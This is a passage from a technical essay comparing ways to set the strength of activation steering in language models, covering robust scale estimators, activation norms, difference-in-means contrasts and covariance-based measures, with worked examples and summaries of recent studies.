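| Square root of winsorized variance, 1% moved at each end | standard deviation after moving the extremes in | 1.018 | 1% | 97% |
| The same, 10% moved at each end | as above | 1.214 | 10% | 71% |

The efficiencies of the MAD, IQR, Sn and Qn come from *Introduction to robscale*, the manual of a CRAN statistics package, and the formula for Sn comes from amplgsl's *Robust Scale Estimates*. Older texts, including Rousseeuw and Hubert's, give the constant for Qn as 2.2219. Nunkesser's *Exact Online $Q_n$ Estimation* (2026) gives 2.2191, which matches the formula 1/(√2 · Φ⁻¹(5/8)), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The two values differ by about 0.1%, far too little to matter for steering.

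The correction constant for a trimmed standard deviation depends on how much the user trims. If the user trims a share γ from each end of a normal distribution, the remaining values have variance σ²(1 − 2zφ(z)/(1 − 2γ)), where z is the cutoff in standard deviations and φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve there. With γ = 10%, z is 1.28 and φ(z) is 0.1755, so the trimmed variance is 0.438σ². Multiplying its square root by 1/√0.438, or 1.511, recovers σ. Without this correction, a push of two trimmed standard deviations would be a third smaller than a push of 2σ, even on normal data.

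Low efficiency is a weak objection to the MAD here, because running more text through a model takes little compute. With 10,000 independent normal projections, the standard error is about 0.7% for the standard deviation and 1.2% for the MAD. The real errors are larger because tokens from one text aren't independent. González Cázares and Jaramillo Gil (2026), in *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics*, warn that the MAD and the Rousseeuw–Croux estimators can become unstable when the data are strongly dependent, heavy-tailed or clustered around several values, and projections may well have all three properties.

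Computing time isn't much of an obstacle either. Ten thousand projections form nearly 50 million pairs, but algorithms for Sn and Qn can avoid listing them all. *Tests for scale changes based on pairwise differences* (2016) gives the computing time for the MAD and Qn as order n log n, about the same as sorting the data.

Sn and Qn also suit lopsided distributions better than the MAD, which treats distances above and below the median alike. *A New 1.4GHz Radio Continuum Map of the Sky South of Declination* (2013) routinely uses Sn instead of the MAD, partly for this reason. Projections on a steering direction can also be lopsided, for instance when a concept is strongly present in a minority of tokens.

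Statisticians have long used the MAD along a direction to find outliers, though not to set the size of a push. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe a method by Stahel and Donoho that projects the data onto every possible direction, measures how many MADs a point lies from the median in each one, and scores the point by the largest of these distances.

Switching from standard deviations to MADs means choosing α again, even if the sample contains no extreme outliers. For example, the Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, with an excess kurtosis of 3. Its standard deviation is about 1.38 times its MAD, so a push of 15σ equals about 21 MADs.

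### When extreme tokens are common

The share of extreme tokens in a calibration sample depends on the length of the texts. LLaMA2-7B has up to two per text, so they can make up 0.2% of a 1,000-token document but 20% of a ten-token sentence.

Trimming 10% from each end may not be enough for short sentences. The largest massive activation in LLaMA2-7B varies little from text to text, so if the steering direction overlaps with it, the extreme projections all fall at the same end. Trimming then removes only half of them, along with the 10% of values at the other end, which are ordinary. The remaining half can still make the trimmed variance very large.

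Trimming that adapts to the data works better. In one dimension, the minimum covariance determinant, which Rousseeuw and Hubert describe for multivariate data, keeps the set of h values with the smallest variance. They recommend keeping about 75% of the data unless a large share is likely to be bad. The discarded values can all come from one end, so this rule could remove all the extreme tokens when they make up 20% of the data. *RobPy* (2024), a Python package, includes a one-dimensional version with a correction for normal data.

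The MAD also doesn't break down when 20% of the tokens are extreme, but it doesn't recover the true spread of the rest. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025) proves that the MAD and the IQR stay bounded under contamination but generally don't converge to the right value, however large the sample. If the ordinary projections are normal and the extreme ones all lie far out on one side, the MAD is about 1% too large when 1% of tokens are extreme, 14% too large at 10%, and 38% too large at 20%. Qn is more efficient, but it is about 60% too large at 20%. These errors are small compared with that of the standard deviation, which may be hundreds of times too large.

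The standard deviation doesn't work well for finding outliers in short texts. If one token in five has the same very large projection, each of these tokens lies only two standard deviations from the mean, however large the projection is, so the common cutoff of 2.5 standard deviations would miss them all. In Rousseeuw and Hubert's faulty data, the measurement of 63.1 is likewise only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, but more than 1,277 MADs from the median.

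The best practical argument for a robust measure is that it limits the damage from extreme tokens that nobody thought to exclude. If the user knows which tokens carry massive activations, leaving them out of the sample is simpler than using any robust estimator and introduces no bias. But some models, such as Falcon-7B, also have massive activations at ordinary words, which a user may not know about in advance.

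### Trimming tokens and trimming coordinates

The calibration sample forms a table with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate of the residual stream. Trimming over tokens removes rows, such as the first token of each text, while trimming over coordinates removes columns, such as the outlier dimensions. The MAD of the projections is taken over tokens, so it gives little weight to a minority of extreme rows, but it does not reduce the weight of a column that is extreme in nearly every row.

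If one coordinate is close to 500 for every token and varies by about 5, its MAD and standard deviation are both about 5, because both measure spread around the coordinate's center rather than distance from zero. The MAD therefore has no advantage here.

The harder case is a coordinate that varies a lot from token to token. Say it has a standard deviation of 50, while every other coordinate has 0.5, and all of them vary independently. Take a steering direction of length 1 that has a weight of 0.1 on the variable coordinate. The standard deviation of the projections is

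√((0.1 × 50)² + 0.99 × 0.5²) ≈ 5.02

If the coordinates are normally distributed, the MAD is also 5.02. The MAD limits the effect of a small group of extreme values, but nearly every token contributes to this variation. Excluding the coordinate gives 0.50, a unit ten times smaller.

Whether 5.02 or 0.50 is the better unit depends on how later layers use the coordinate. In the model where Qiu and colleagues found a learned weight of 0.004 at an outlier dimension, 5.02 would probably overstate the variation that matters, because the next block receives very little of that coordinate. In a model whose later layers do use the coordinate, 0.50 would understate that variation. A sample of activations isn't enough to choose between the two units, because the choice depends on the model's weights. Robust versions of the full covariance matrix have the same problem.

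A user could also pool every number in the table and take a single MAD. Outlier dimensions and massive activations would barely affect it, since LLaMA2-7B has only 10 outlier dimensions among its 4,096 coordinates, and massive activations are rarer still. But the pooled MAD measures the spread of a typical coordinate rather than the spread along the steering direction, and two directions in the same layer can have very different spreads. Using it therefore loses the main advantage of ITI's σ, which is that it adjusts to the steering direction.

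### Where robust measures fail

The MAD is zero when more than half the values are identical. This is normal for the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a long list of features, most of which are zero on any given token. If a feature is active on 5% of tokens, its MAD is zero, so a steering strength set as a multiple of the MAD is also zero. Sn and Qn are also zero once more than half the values are zero, because more than a quarter of all pairs then have a distance of zero. The IQR is zero once a little over three quarters of the values are zero. Some software adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, but this doesn't produce a meaningful unit. Projections on an ordinary steering vector are rarely exactly zero, so the problem mainly affects steering with sparse features.

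Distributions with two humps cause a subtler error. A concept may be absent from some tokens, with projections near 0, and present in others, with projections near 10. Suppose the standard deviation within each group is 1. The results then depend on how common the concept is in the calibration texts:

| Tokens with the concept | Standard deviation | MAD | Qn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.1 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
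| 30% | 4.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

With equal groups, the median falls in the gap between the humps, and nearly every token is about 5 away from it. When the smaller group makes up 30% of the tokens, the median moves into the larger hump and the MAD drops to a quarter of its former value, even though only the choice of texts has changed, not the model. The standard deviation varies much less, so it is the more dependable unit on this kind of data. Qn is also fairly stable, but it mostly measures the spread within each group rather than the distance between them, which may matter more to a user who wants to add the concept.

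This case can easily arise in practice. A difference-in-means vector comes from examples with and without a behaviour, usually in equal numbers, and the same examples are the obvious sample for measuring spread. If the vector separates the two groups well, the MAD will be least stable on that sample.

A robust measure may also discard variation that the model uses. *Tests for scale changes based on pairwise differences* makes a similar point about detecting sudden changes in a series, where a high breakdown point is counterproductive because the test should find the unusual values. Rousseeuw and Hubert stress that outliers needn't be errors and may belong to a different population. If a model represents refusal strongly on 5% of tokens, those tokens could be the sample's best evidence of how far activations normally move along the refusal direction.

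Massive activations are a better target for exclusion because they hardly vary with the meaning of the text. Excluding them when calculating the unit doesn't harm the model, since the activations themselves stay in place. However, an estimator that receives only projections treats a rare concept and a sink token the same way.

### Robust ways of computing the steering vector

No published experiment appears to have directly compared the MAD or the trimmed variance with the standard deviation as a unit of steering strength. The closest experiments apply robust methods to the steering vector itself. They are relevant because a user who adds α times a raw difference in means uses the length of that difference as the unit, so anything that changes the length also changes the strength.

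In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) deliberately corrupted the examples used to compute steering vectors. They tested six behaviours, including power seeking and a survival instinct, in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. Each behaviour had 800 pairs of examples for computing the vector and 200 questions for testing it. They chose α once, using clean data, and kept it fixed while corrupting up to 40% of the pairs. They measured success by how much the model favoured the answer that showed the behaviour.

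One set of tests replaced examples with strings of random characters, which shortened the vector but left its direction almost exactly the same. Another swapped the two labels on some pairs, which again changed the direction little but shortened the vector much more. The amount of shortening differs because the vector is the difference between the two groups' averages. If the same kind of nonsense replaces 30% of both groups, the averages move towards a common point and the difference shrinks to 70% of its length. If 30% of the pairs have swapped labels, each average also includes 30% of the opposite group, and the difference shrinks to 40%.

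The shorter vector weakened the steering because α stayed fixed. Random text did little harm, but swapping the labels in more than 20% of pairs clearly reduced the effect for most behaviours. Anderson and colleagues point out that retuning the length would leave steering almost unaffected by this kind of corruption. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as ITI does, would also cancel the shrinkage, although bad examples could still distort the σ that ITI then multiplies by.

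Replacing the ordinary average with a robust one helped in most of these tests. The method that worked, by Lee and Valiant, uses the ordinary average to find the central part of the data, then takes a second average in which points outside that part count less the farther away they are. When up to 30% of the examples were random text, it performed as well as an average of the clean examples alone. When labels were swapped, it restored much of the vector's lost length but did not correct the small change in its direction.

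Anderson and colleagues also tried other robust averages: a median of means, a method that prunes coordinates one at a time, and one that looks for suspicious directions in the data. Most gave nearly the same results as the ordinary average, and some found no outliers to remove. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the activations not being normally distributed and to the small number of examples relative to the number of dimensions. The small number of examples can't fully explain it, because results changed little when they used 8,068 pairs instead of 800. Methods with a good record in the statistical literature therefore may not work on activations.

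Even Lee and Valiant's method sometimes gave less weight to the genuine examples when the researchers mixed in data for a different behaviour with a similar steering vector, and the result moved closer to the unwanted behaviour. The MAD has the same weakness with rare concepts, because a value's distance from the majority doesn't show whether it is wrong. The experiments also corrupted the data with bad texts, not massive activations, so they don't show how well robust averages handle activations thousands of times larger than the rest.

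In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on extreme lengths. They computed 500 difference vectors for each of 20 concepts, using five pairs of contrasting prompts and 100 questions. The longest vectors have the most influence on an ordinary average. The alternative was to rescale each vector to length 1 before averaging, so that all 500 count equally.

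On Gemma 3 27B, this improved 12 of the 20 concepts, and none lost more than one point on a 0-to-100 scale that combines expression of the concept with text quality. The biggest gain, 6.54 points, was for a concept that makes the model dwell on the Golden Gate Bridge. A few of that concept's difference vectors were about ten times longer than the rest. Massive activations at ordinary words could be the cause, since the vectors average over all the words in a response. Owen and colleagues found such activations in other Gemma-3 models, but Robertson and colleagues don't trace the long vectors to particular tokens, so this explanation is only a guess.

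On Gemma 3 27B, the gain for a concept was also larger when the lengths varied more relative to their average (r = 0.65). This relationship disappeared on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B, where lengths varied less, and the team recommends the ordinary average for those models. Even so, equal weighting produced the best vector found for 6 of 20 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and 5 of 20 on Llama 3.3 70B, so a user of those models can't assume in advance whether it will help. Because the team searched for the best layer and coefficient, these results are mainly evidence about the vector's direction, not its length.

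The same work shows that trimming can remove something useful. For a concept that makes the model invent facts, dropping prompt pairs whose average direction disagreed with the others raised the score by 3.19 points on Gemma 2 2B but lowered it by 1.34 on Gemma 3 27B in matched tests. The larger model performed well with the unusual prompts, and removing them took away helpful variety. In a separate test on eight concepts, dropping the most inconsistent prompt lowered the score by 0.7 points on average.

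Another option is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) included it in *Steering Awareness*, a study of whether models can learn to detect that they are being steered. In Gemma 2 9B, the geometric-median vector had a cosine similarity of 0.937 with the ordinary one, an angle of about 20 degrees. A model trained to detect ordinary steering vectors detected the geometric-median vector 96% of the time and the ordinary kind 89% of the time. The researchers rescaled all the vectors to the same length, so the test shows that the two point in similar directions but not how their lengths would differ. They also took activations only at the last token of each prompt, where massive activations are unlikely.

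### MAD and percentile-based scaling

*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) applies the MAD to measurements of model activations, but to detect whether a model saw particular test questions during reinforcement learning, not to steer it. The method changes each question slightly and measures how its internal representation moves in every layer. It takes logarithms of these measurements because they span several orders of magnitude. It then expresses each one as a distance from the median for clean questions, in units of 1.4826 times the MAD, so that a few extreme samples can't inflate the scale. This makes results from different layers comparable, which is also useful for steering. However, the method's success at detection is not evidence that a push of two MADs has similar effects in different layers.

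The closest thing to a robust unit in actual steering is the percentile-based scaling in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, a method for testing language models for bias. Take a vector for gender. The researchers first give each validation text a score, the difference between the model's probabilities for female and male continuations. They divide the texts into those with positive and negative scores. Next they take the 90th percentile of the projections in the positive group and the 10th percentile in the negative group, and find the distance between the two. They do the same with the scores. The unit is the first distance divided by the second:

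k = (projection range) / (score range)

If the projections range from −8 to 12 and the scores from −0.8 to 0.8, k is 20/1.6 = 12.5. Before steering, the method removes the activation's component along the gender direction, relative to neutral texts. It then adds λ times 12.5 along that direction, with λ between −1 and 1. Each λ therefore corresponds to a score on the model's own scale from male to female.

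This unit avoids two of the failures described above. A handful of extreme projections can't affect it, because in each group the most extreme 10% count only by their rank. When the projections form two humps, it keeps the distance between them, however many texts each group contains, because it takes one percentile from each group. But if more than 10% of the positive group had huge projections, the 90th percentile would be one of them. The unit also needs a score for every text, which is easy to compute for gender but harder for a quality such as politeness.

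The researchers acknowledge that their validation texts may not represent the inputs in a real audit, which is also a problem for the MAD and the trimmed variance. A robust estimator keeps a few unusual values in the calibration sample from distorting the unit, but the unit will still be wrong if the whole sample differs from the text the model later processes.

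## The case for scaling by activation norm or by the concept's own contrast

The standard deviation and its robust substitutes measure how much activations vary. Many papers from 2026 instead measure steering strength against a length. Some use the norm of the activations being steered. Others use the length of the difference-in-means vector, called the contrast or class gap.

Scaling by activation norm expresses the steering strength as a relative norm dose, η, which is the length of the added vector divided by the typical activation norm at that layer. At η = 0.1, the added vector is a tenth as long as a typical activation. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) adopts this unit because raw coefficients aren't comparable between models. In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), for example, they range from 8 to 14 in a Llama model and from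 200 to 1,200 in a Gemma model.

### What the next block receives

The best argument for η is that RMSNorm makes a block's input depend on the direction of h and not on its length. With the learned weights included, the formula for coordinate i is

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d + ε)

Here d is the number of coordinates, gᵢ is the learned weight, or gain, for coordinate i, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

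Now add a push of length η‖h‖ in a direction u, where u has length 1 and is perpendicular to h. By Pythagoras's theorem, the new vector has length ‖h‖√(1 + η²). Before the gains, the block therefore receives

√d · (h/‖h‖ + ηu) / √(1 + η²)

The angle does not depend on the length of h, so a push with η = 0.1 turns the vector by 5.7 degrees whether the token's norm is 3 or 3,000. The angle is 27 degrees with η = 0.5 and 45 degrees with η = 1.

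By the same formula, a strong push weakens the rest of the block's input as well as adding the concept. Everything that was already in the vector shrinks by a factor of √(1 + η²), to 99.5% of its former size at η = 0.1, 89% at η = 0.5 and 71% at η = 1. An intervention that shortens the vector can have the opposite effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measured this rescaling at the model's final normalization, using true statements as input. As the dose increased, the factor applied to other components' contributions rose from 1.02 to 1.16 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and fell from 1.00 to 0.89 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

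The RMSNorm argument applies only to a block's input. RMSNorm doesn't rescale the residual stream itself, and later blocks add to it. If the stream's norm doubles over the next ten layers and nothing amplifies or cancels the added vector, η falls by half. Some steering methods rescale the steered activation to its original length, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares them with plain addition to separate the effect of the angle from that of the norm. Restoring the length doesn't affect the next block's input, because RMSNorm removes the length anyway. It only changes how large the steered activation is relative to what later blocks add.

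The learned gains are a more serious problem for η in models with outlier dimensions. Suppose a token has a norm of 100 and one outlier coordinate has the value 99.5. The other coordinates together then have a norm of only about 10. A push with η = 0.1 that avoids the outlier coordinate also has length 10. If the gain at the outlier is 0.004, like the one Qiu and colleagues found, and the other gains are 1, the outlier almost vanishes from the block's input. The push is then nominally 10% of the token's norm, but about 100% of the norm of the content that the block can use.

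*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) sets steering strength as a fraction of the activation norm, and Gemma 3 needed smaller fractions than the other models. The paper attributes this to Gemma 3's far larger norm, but using a fraction of the norm should already account for that. The reason may instead be that a few huge coordinates supply most of Gemma 3's norm, so that a given fraction would steer it more strongly than other models. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

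### Mean, median or root mean square

The norm varies from token to token, so the user has to decide how to summarize it. The mean over a calibration sample is a common choice. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), for example, takes the mean norm at a layer over 40 images and adds an emotion vector with half that norm at every image token. *Abstention is not Refusal* uses the median. *Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) uses the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared norm.

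These choices can give very different doses when the sample includes a massive activation. For example, if the two largest values recorded in LLaMA2-7B, 2,622 and 1,547, both belong to the first token of a 20-token prompt, that token has a norm of about 3,044. Suppose each of the other 19 tokens has a norm of 32, which is the norm of 4,096 coordinates with a root mean square of 0.5. The table shows the push that a nominal η of 0.1 would produce.

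| Unit | Value | Length of push | Relative to an ordinary token | Relative to the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median norm | 32 | 3.2 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Mean norm | 183 | 18 | 57% | 0.6% |
| Root mean square of norms | 680 | 68 | 213% | 2.2% |
| Each token's own norm | 32 or 3,044 | 3.2 or 304 | 10% | 10% |

Scaling by the root mean square norm would make a dose of "10%" turn an ordinary token's vector by about 65 degrees, because squaring the norms gives the first token overwhelming weight. The standard deviation has the same problem because it squares deviations.

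Massive activations affect the norm more than σ in one way, because the norm includes every coordinate, whatever the steering direction. They would inflate the unit even for a steering vector with zeros at the extreme coordinates.

Longer prompts reduce the outlier's effect, but more for the mean norm than for the root mean square. If the prompt had 1,000 tokens and still only one was extreme, the mean norm would be 35, close to the ordinary value of 32. The root mean square would be about 101, more than three times that value.

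*Abstention is not Refusal* reports that the mean and median norms differ by only about 1% at the layers it steers. By the arithmetic above, one extreme token in a 1,000-token LLaMA2-7B prompt would produce a difference of 9%. The study's sample therefore probably contained very few extreme tokens or none, because of either the models and layers or the token positions sampled. The 1% figure doesn't show that the mean is safe in general. The median takes no extra work to compute and prevents a few extreme tokens from inflating the steering strength.

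La Cava and Tagarelli's experiment gives more reason for concern. They studied whether a story about someone's past good or bad deeds influences the choice a model then makes on that person's behalf. They built a steering vector from the difference between morally positive and neutral histories and added it at every position in the prompt. To compare eight models fairly, they set η to 0.10 in all of them, relative to the root mean square of the norms at all non-padding positions, including the first token.

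One of the eight models was OLMo 2 7B, in which Owen and colleagues found no massive activations. Others came from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, which do have them at the beginning-of-sequence token. At layers where these occur, η = 0.10 would be a larger push relative to ordinary tokens than it is in OLMo. La Cava and Tagarelli found the largest changes in the probability of the morally positive choice in Gemma 2. It rose 17.1 percentage points in the 2B model when they added the vector and fell 16.4 points in the 9B model when they subtracted it. Massive activations could have contributed to these changes by inflating the unit in which η is measured. But Gemma 2 9B also responded most strongly to the stories without steering, so it may be more sensitive to moral history.

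### Scaling by each token's own norm

A user can avoid the choice of average by scaling the push separately at every token:

h′ = h + η‖h‖u

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does this, trying values of η from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This version follows most directly from the RMSNorm argument. It also needs no calibration sample, so one token's massive activation can't distort the strength of the push at another. But users can't store the push in the model's bias weights, as they can with ITI, because it depends on ‖h‖ and must be recomputed for each token.

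Scaling by each token's own norm turns a sink token's activation as far as any other token's, which the other versions mostly avoid. In the 20-token example, η = 0.1 adds a vector of length 304 to the first token, nearly ten times as long as an ordinary token's activation, and turns the first token's activation by 5.7 degrees. Adding a vector of length 3.2 to every token would turn it by only 0.06 degrees, so the sink would keep working as before.

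That could matter a lot, because sink tokens receive much of the attention but normally add almost nothing to a head's output. If steering turns the sink's vector towards the concept, the sink may pass on a larger vector, and every later token that attends to the sink would receive some of that vector. The steering would also outlast the massive activations, because the block that cancels them near the end of the network would not cancel the 304 that the user added.

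These consequences follow from the mechanism, but no experiment appears to have measured them. A user can easily avoid them by steering only newly generated tokens or by skipping sink tokens. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* steers during generation, so its good results don't show whether scaling by the token's own norm is safe at the start of a prompt.

### The contrast as one unit

Strength can be measured in units of the concept's own contrast, such as the difference between the model's average activations on fearful scenes and on neutral scenes. A strength of 1 adds that difference, which is a change the model makes by itself when its input changes. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) uses this unit, without naming it, in an art installation where a raw difference-in-means vector makes Llama 3.2 3B's continuation of a Joseph Conrad novella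 calmer or stormier.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) gives the most explicit defence of scaling by the contrast. The study uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, to judge from photographs whether buildings are safe after an earthquake. Without steering, the model recognized only 27.0% of the unsafe buildings. Zhou computed a fear vector from emotional scenes that showed no structural damage and added it while the model assessed the buildings. At a strength of half the contrast, the fear vector raised that share to 75.7%, while a random vector of the same length had no significant effect.

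In the three layers Zhou took the vectors from, the average activation norms ranged from about 244 to 391 and the contrasts from 33 to 59. At a strength of 1, the steering vector would therefore be about seven times larger if scaled by the norm than by the contrast. Zhou argues that scaling by the norm would have pushed activations far outside the range seen in training and ruined the output.

This is a good reason not to use α = 1 with the norm as the unit, but not a reason to reject the norm itself. Half a contrast in these layers equals an η of about 0.07, close to the 0.10 that La Cava and Tagarelli used. Either unit can express the same push, and Zhou didn't test where norm scaling would fail. Larger values of η aren't always absurd, since the vision-language study of emotions used 0.5. However, that study measured only the next-token probabilities of emotion words, so it doesn't show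 that the model could still write normally.

Zhou's results also show that adding one contrast can sharply reduce accuracy. This counts against reading the contrast as a change that ordinary inputs produce, since adding such a change should be fairly harmless. On the emotion task used to choose the strength, one fear contrast lowered accuracy averaged over four classes from 61.1% to 33.9%, where chance is 25%. Half a sadness contrast made the model answer "sadness" for nearly every image, though half a happiness contrast caused no such failure.

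Part of the reason may be that Zhou defined a vector in each of three neighbouring layers. If all three are added in the same run, their effects add up, and a nominal strength of 1 could amount to nearly three times the contrast by the last layer. Each vector is also a difference between two averages rather than a change fitted to one image, so adding the fear vector to an image that already looks frightening takes the activation beyond where frightening images usually are.

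Other concepts can be steered at much larger multiples of their contrast. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) measured strength in multiples of the average displacement between two languages and tried values up to 30. In one layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, a strength of 5 made 99.4% of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. In the other direction, a strength of 2 reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.3%. This unit is somewhat smaller than a full contrast because it includes only the displacement along one principal component, which can't be longer than the full difference between the averages. Even so, a strength of 5 for language and 0.5 for fear make it hard to believe that one contrast means the same thing for every concept.

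### Outliers and the contrast

The contrast has an advantage over the norm when massive activations are present, because they are nearly constant from text to text and mostly cancel when the user subtracts one average from the other. An outlier dimension that hardly varies cancels in the same way.

The cancellation can fail if the user averages activations over all tokens in each text and the two groups of texts differ in length. A massive activation of 2,622 at the first token adds 262 to the average for a 10-token text, but only 131 for a 20-token text. If rude replies had 10 tokens and polite ones had 20, the "politeness" vector would contain a difference of 131 at that coordinate, four times an ordinary token's entire norm in the earlier example. Both the direction and the unit would then mostly reflect length. Zhou and Srivastav avoid this by taking activations only at the last token.

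Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, do average over all tokens, but their texts are hospital discharge notes, usually long enough to dilute a single extreme token. They express strength as a fraction of the median contrast length, which was 666.6 in Gemma-3-4B and 18.1 in Qwen3-8B. A steering vector as long as Qwen's median contrast would be less than 3% as long as Gemma's, and a fixed strength carried over between models had almost no effect. Taking the median over several concepts also keeps one unusually long vector from setting the scale for all of them.

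### Converting between units

A user who knows the lengths involved can convert one unit into another. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, compare steering vectors for refusal computed from different datasets. They first rescale each vector to length 1, because otherwise a dataset that happens to give a longer vector would seem more efficient, needing a smaller coefficient for the same push. They then convert the strength back into contrasts with

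c = αs / ‖v‖

where αs is the length of the push, ‖v‖ is the length of the original difference-in-means vector, and c = 1 is one full contrast. If v has length 8, for example, a push of length 4 is half a contrast. Dividing the same push by the layer's typical norm instead of ‖v‖ gives η.

The contrast is also closely related to σ, the unit in ITI. Suppose a sample contains equal numbers of examples with and without the behaviour, and let D be the contrast. Along the difference-in-means direction, the variance of the whole sample is

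σ² = σ_w² + D²/4

where σ_w is the standard deviation within each group. It follows that D can't exceed 2σ, however well the behaviour separates the groups. ITI's usual push of 15σ is therefore at least about 7.5 contrasts in every head it steers.

Bodin and colleagues found that their refusal and compliance groups were about 3.3 within-group standard deviations apart in Tülu-3-8B and 2.7 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. By the formula, one contrast is about 1.7σ in the first model and 1.6σ in the second. When groups are this well separated and the sample contains no extreme tokens, the contrast is a nearly constant multiple of σ. The multiple is much smaller when a behaviour separates the groups poorly, because the contrast shrinks towards zero while σ doesn't.

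If all d coordinates varied equally and independently around zero, σ would be the norm divided by √d in every direction. With 4,096 coordinates, a push of η = 0.1 would then be 6.4σ. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a push can be small relative to the whole vector and still lie far outside the normal range along its own direction.

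### When to use each unit

The norm is the more practical unit without two groups to compare. *Many Are My Names* (2026) steers with individual features of a sparse autoencoder, which are directions of length 1 with no contrast of their own, and multiplies each by a scale measured for the whole layer. The norm also suits comparisons between unrelated directions, such as a steering vector and a random control, because both then move the activation the same distance.

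A steering vector's length seems to predict general damage better than it predicts the intended effect. At η = 0.10, La Cava and Tagarelli's steering lowered scores on standard benchmarks by an average of 0.92%, and random vectors of the same length lowered them by 0.95%. In Srivastav's experiment, vectors of equal length produced 99.4% Chinese text in one direction and 2.7% in another. Damage may depend more on direction when steering is stronger, as with ITI at 20σ, where the effect on the model's predictions depended strongly on the direction.

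The contrast is preferable when the user has good examples of both states and wants to move the model from one to the other. Unlike the norm, it adapts to the concept, but it also depends on the examples. Extremely polite texts give a longer contrast than mildly polite ones, and mislabelled pairs shorten it, as Anderson and colleagues found. Even two random groups from the same population differ by chance. With n examples in each, the distance between their averages is about √(2/n) times the typical distance of an activation from the overall mean. For the 128 examples per group that Bodin and colleagues used, that is 12.5% of the typical distance. A user who finds a contrast of about that size may be measuring noise, in which case a strength of "one contrast" would be unrelated to the concept.

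Papers can give both lengths so that readers don't have to choose between them, and some come close to doing so. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026), for instance, rescales its vectors to the average contrast in each layer and reports η alongside the coefficient. For models with massive activations, papers that report η also need to state which tokens the norm includes, since that choice alone changed the unit from 32 to 680 in the 20-token example.

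## The case for using the full covariance of the activations

Each unit so far describes a layer by one number, such as its typical norm or the spread of its activations along the steering direction. Some researchers think one number isn't enough, because activations vary far more in some directions than in others and many coordinates are correlated. A steering vector can be small relative to the spread along its own direction and still produce a combination of coordinates that hardly ever occurs without steering.

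### Covariance, Mahalanobis distance and whitening

The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high at the same time, and the covariance of a coordinate with itself is its variance. The covariance matrix Σ holds these values for every pair of coordinates, about 8.4 million distinct numbers in a model with 4,096 coordinates. It also gives the standard deviation along any direction u of length 1:

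σ² = uᵀΣu

The Mahalanobis distance uses Σ to measure how unusual a point x is, given the mean μ:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With a single coordinate, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. Now suppose two coordinates each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. They usually move together, so the standard deviation is 3 along the diagonal (1, 1) but only 1 along (1, −1). The table compares three steps of equal length.

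| Step from the mean | Length | Standard deviations along its own direction | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 4.24 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (3, −3) | 4.24 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| (4.24, 0) | 4.24 | 1.90 | 3.16 |

The last row is the best argument for using the full covariance matrix. Moving the first coordinate by 1.9 standard deviations is fairly ordinary, but doing so without moving the second is rare. Unlike ITI's σ, the Mahalanobis distance accounts for this. A step's Mahalanobis distance is never smaller than its size in σ, and the two are equal only when the step follows one of the data's principal axes.

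Whitening is a change of coordinates that removes these differences. *Unscented and Higher-Order Linear Covariance Fidelity Checks and Measures of Non-Gaussianity* (2025) defines it as any linear transformation that makes the covariance matrix the identity, so every coordinate has variance 1 and no two are correlated. In the example, dividing the component along (1, 1) by 3 is enough. The Mahalanobis distance is then the ordinary distance between whitened points. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) proves this by writing Σ as CCᵀ, which turns (x − y)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − y) into ‖C⁻¹(x − y)‖².

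Estimating Σ well enough to invert it takes a lot of data. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) whitens activations to compare two directions in a model, using 600 activations per layer. A sample of that size can vary in at most 599 directions, so in a model with thousands of coordinates the estimated Σ has no inverse. The paper applies the usual remedy, which is to add a small constant (0.001) to every variance. In directions where the sample doesn't vary, that constant alone sets the scale, and a step of length 1 counts as about 32 standard deviations whatever the model's true variance is.

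### COAST

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, use a matrix of this kind to choose where a steered activation should end up. Steering towards one feature also changes how well the activation aligns with others, which they call collateral damage. If h is the original activation, x the steered one and f the direction of some other feature, the change in alignment is fᵀ(x − h). The average of its square over all other features is

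J(x) = (x − h)ᵀ Σ_f (x − h)

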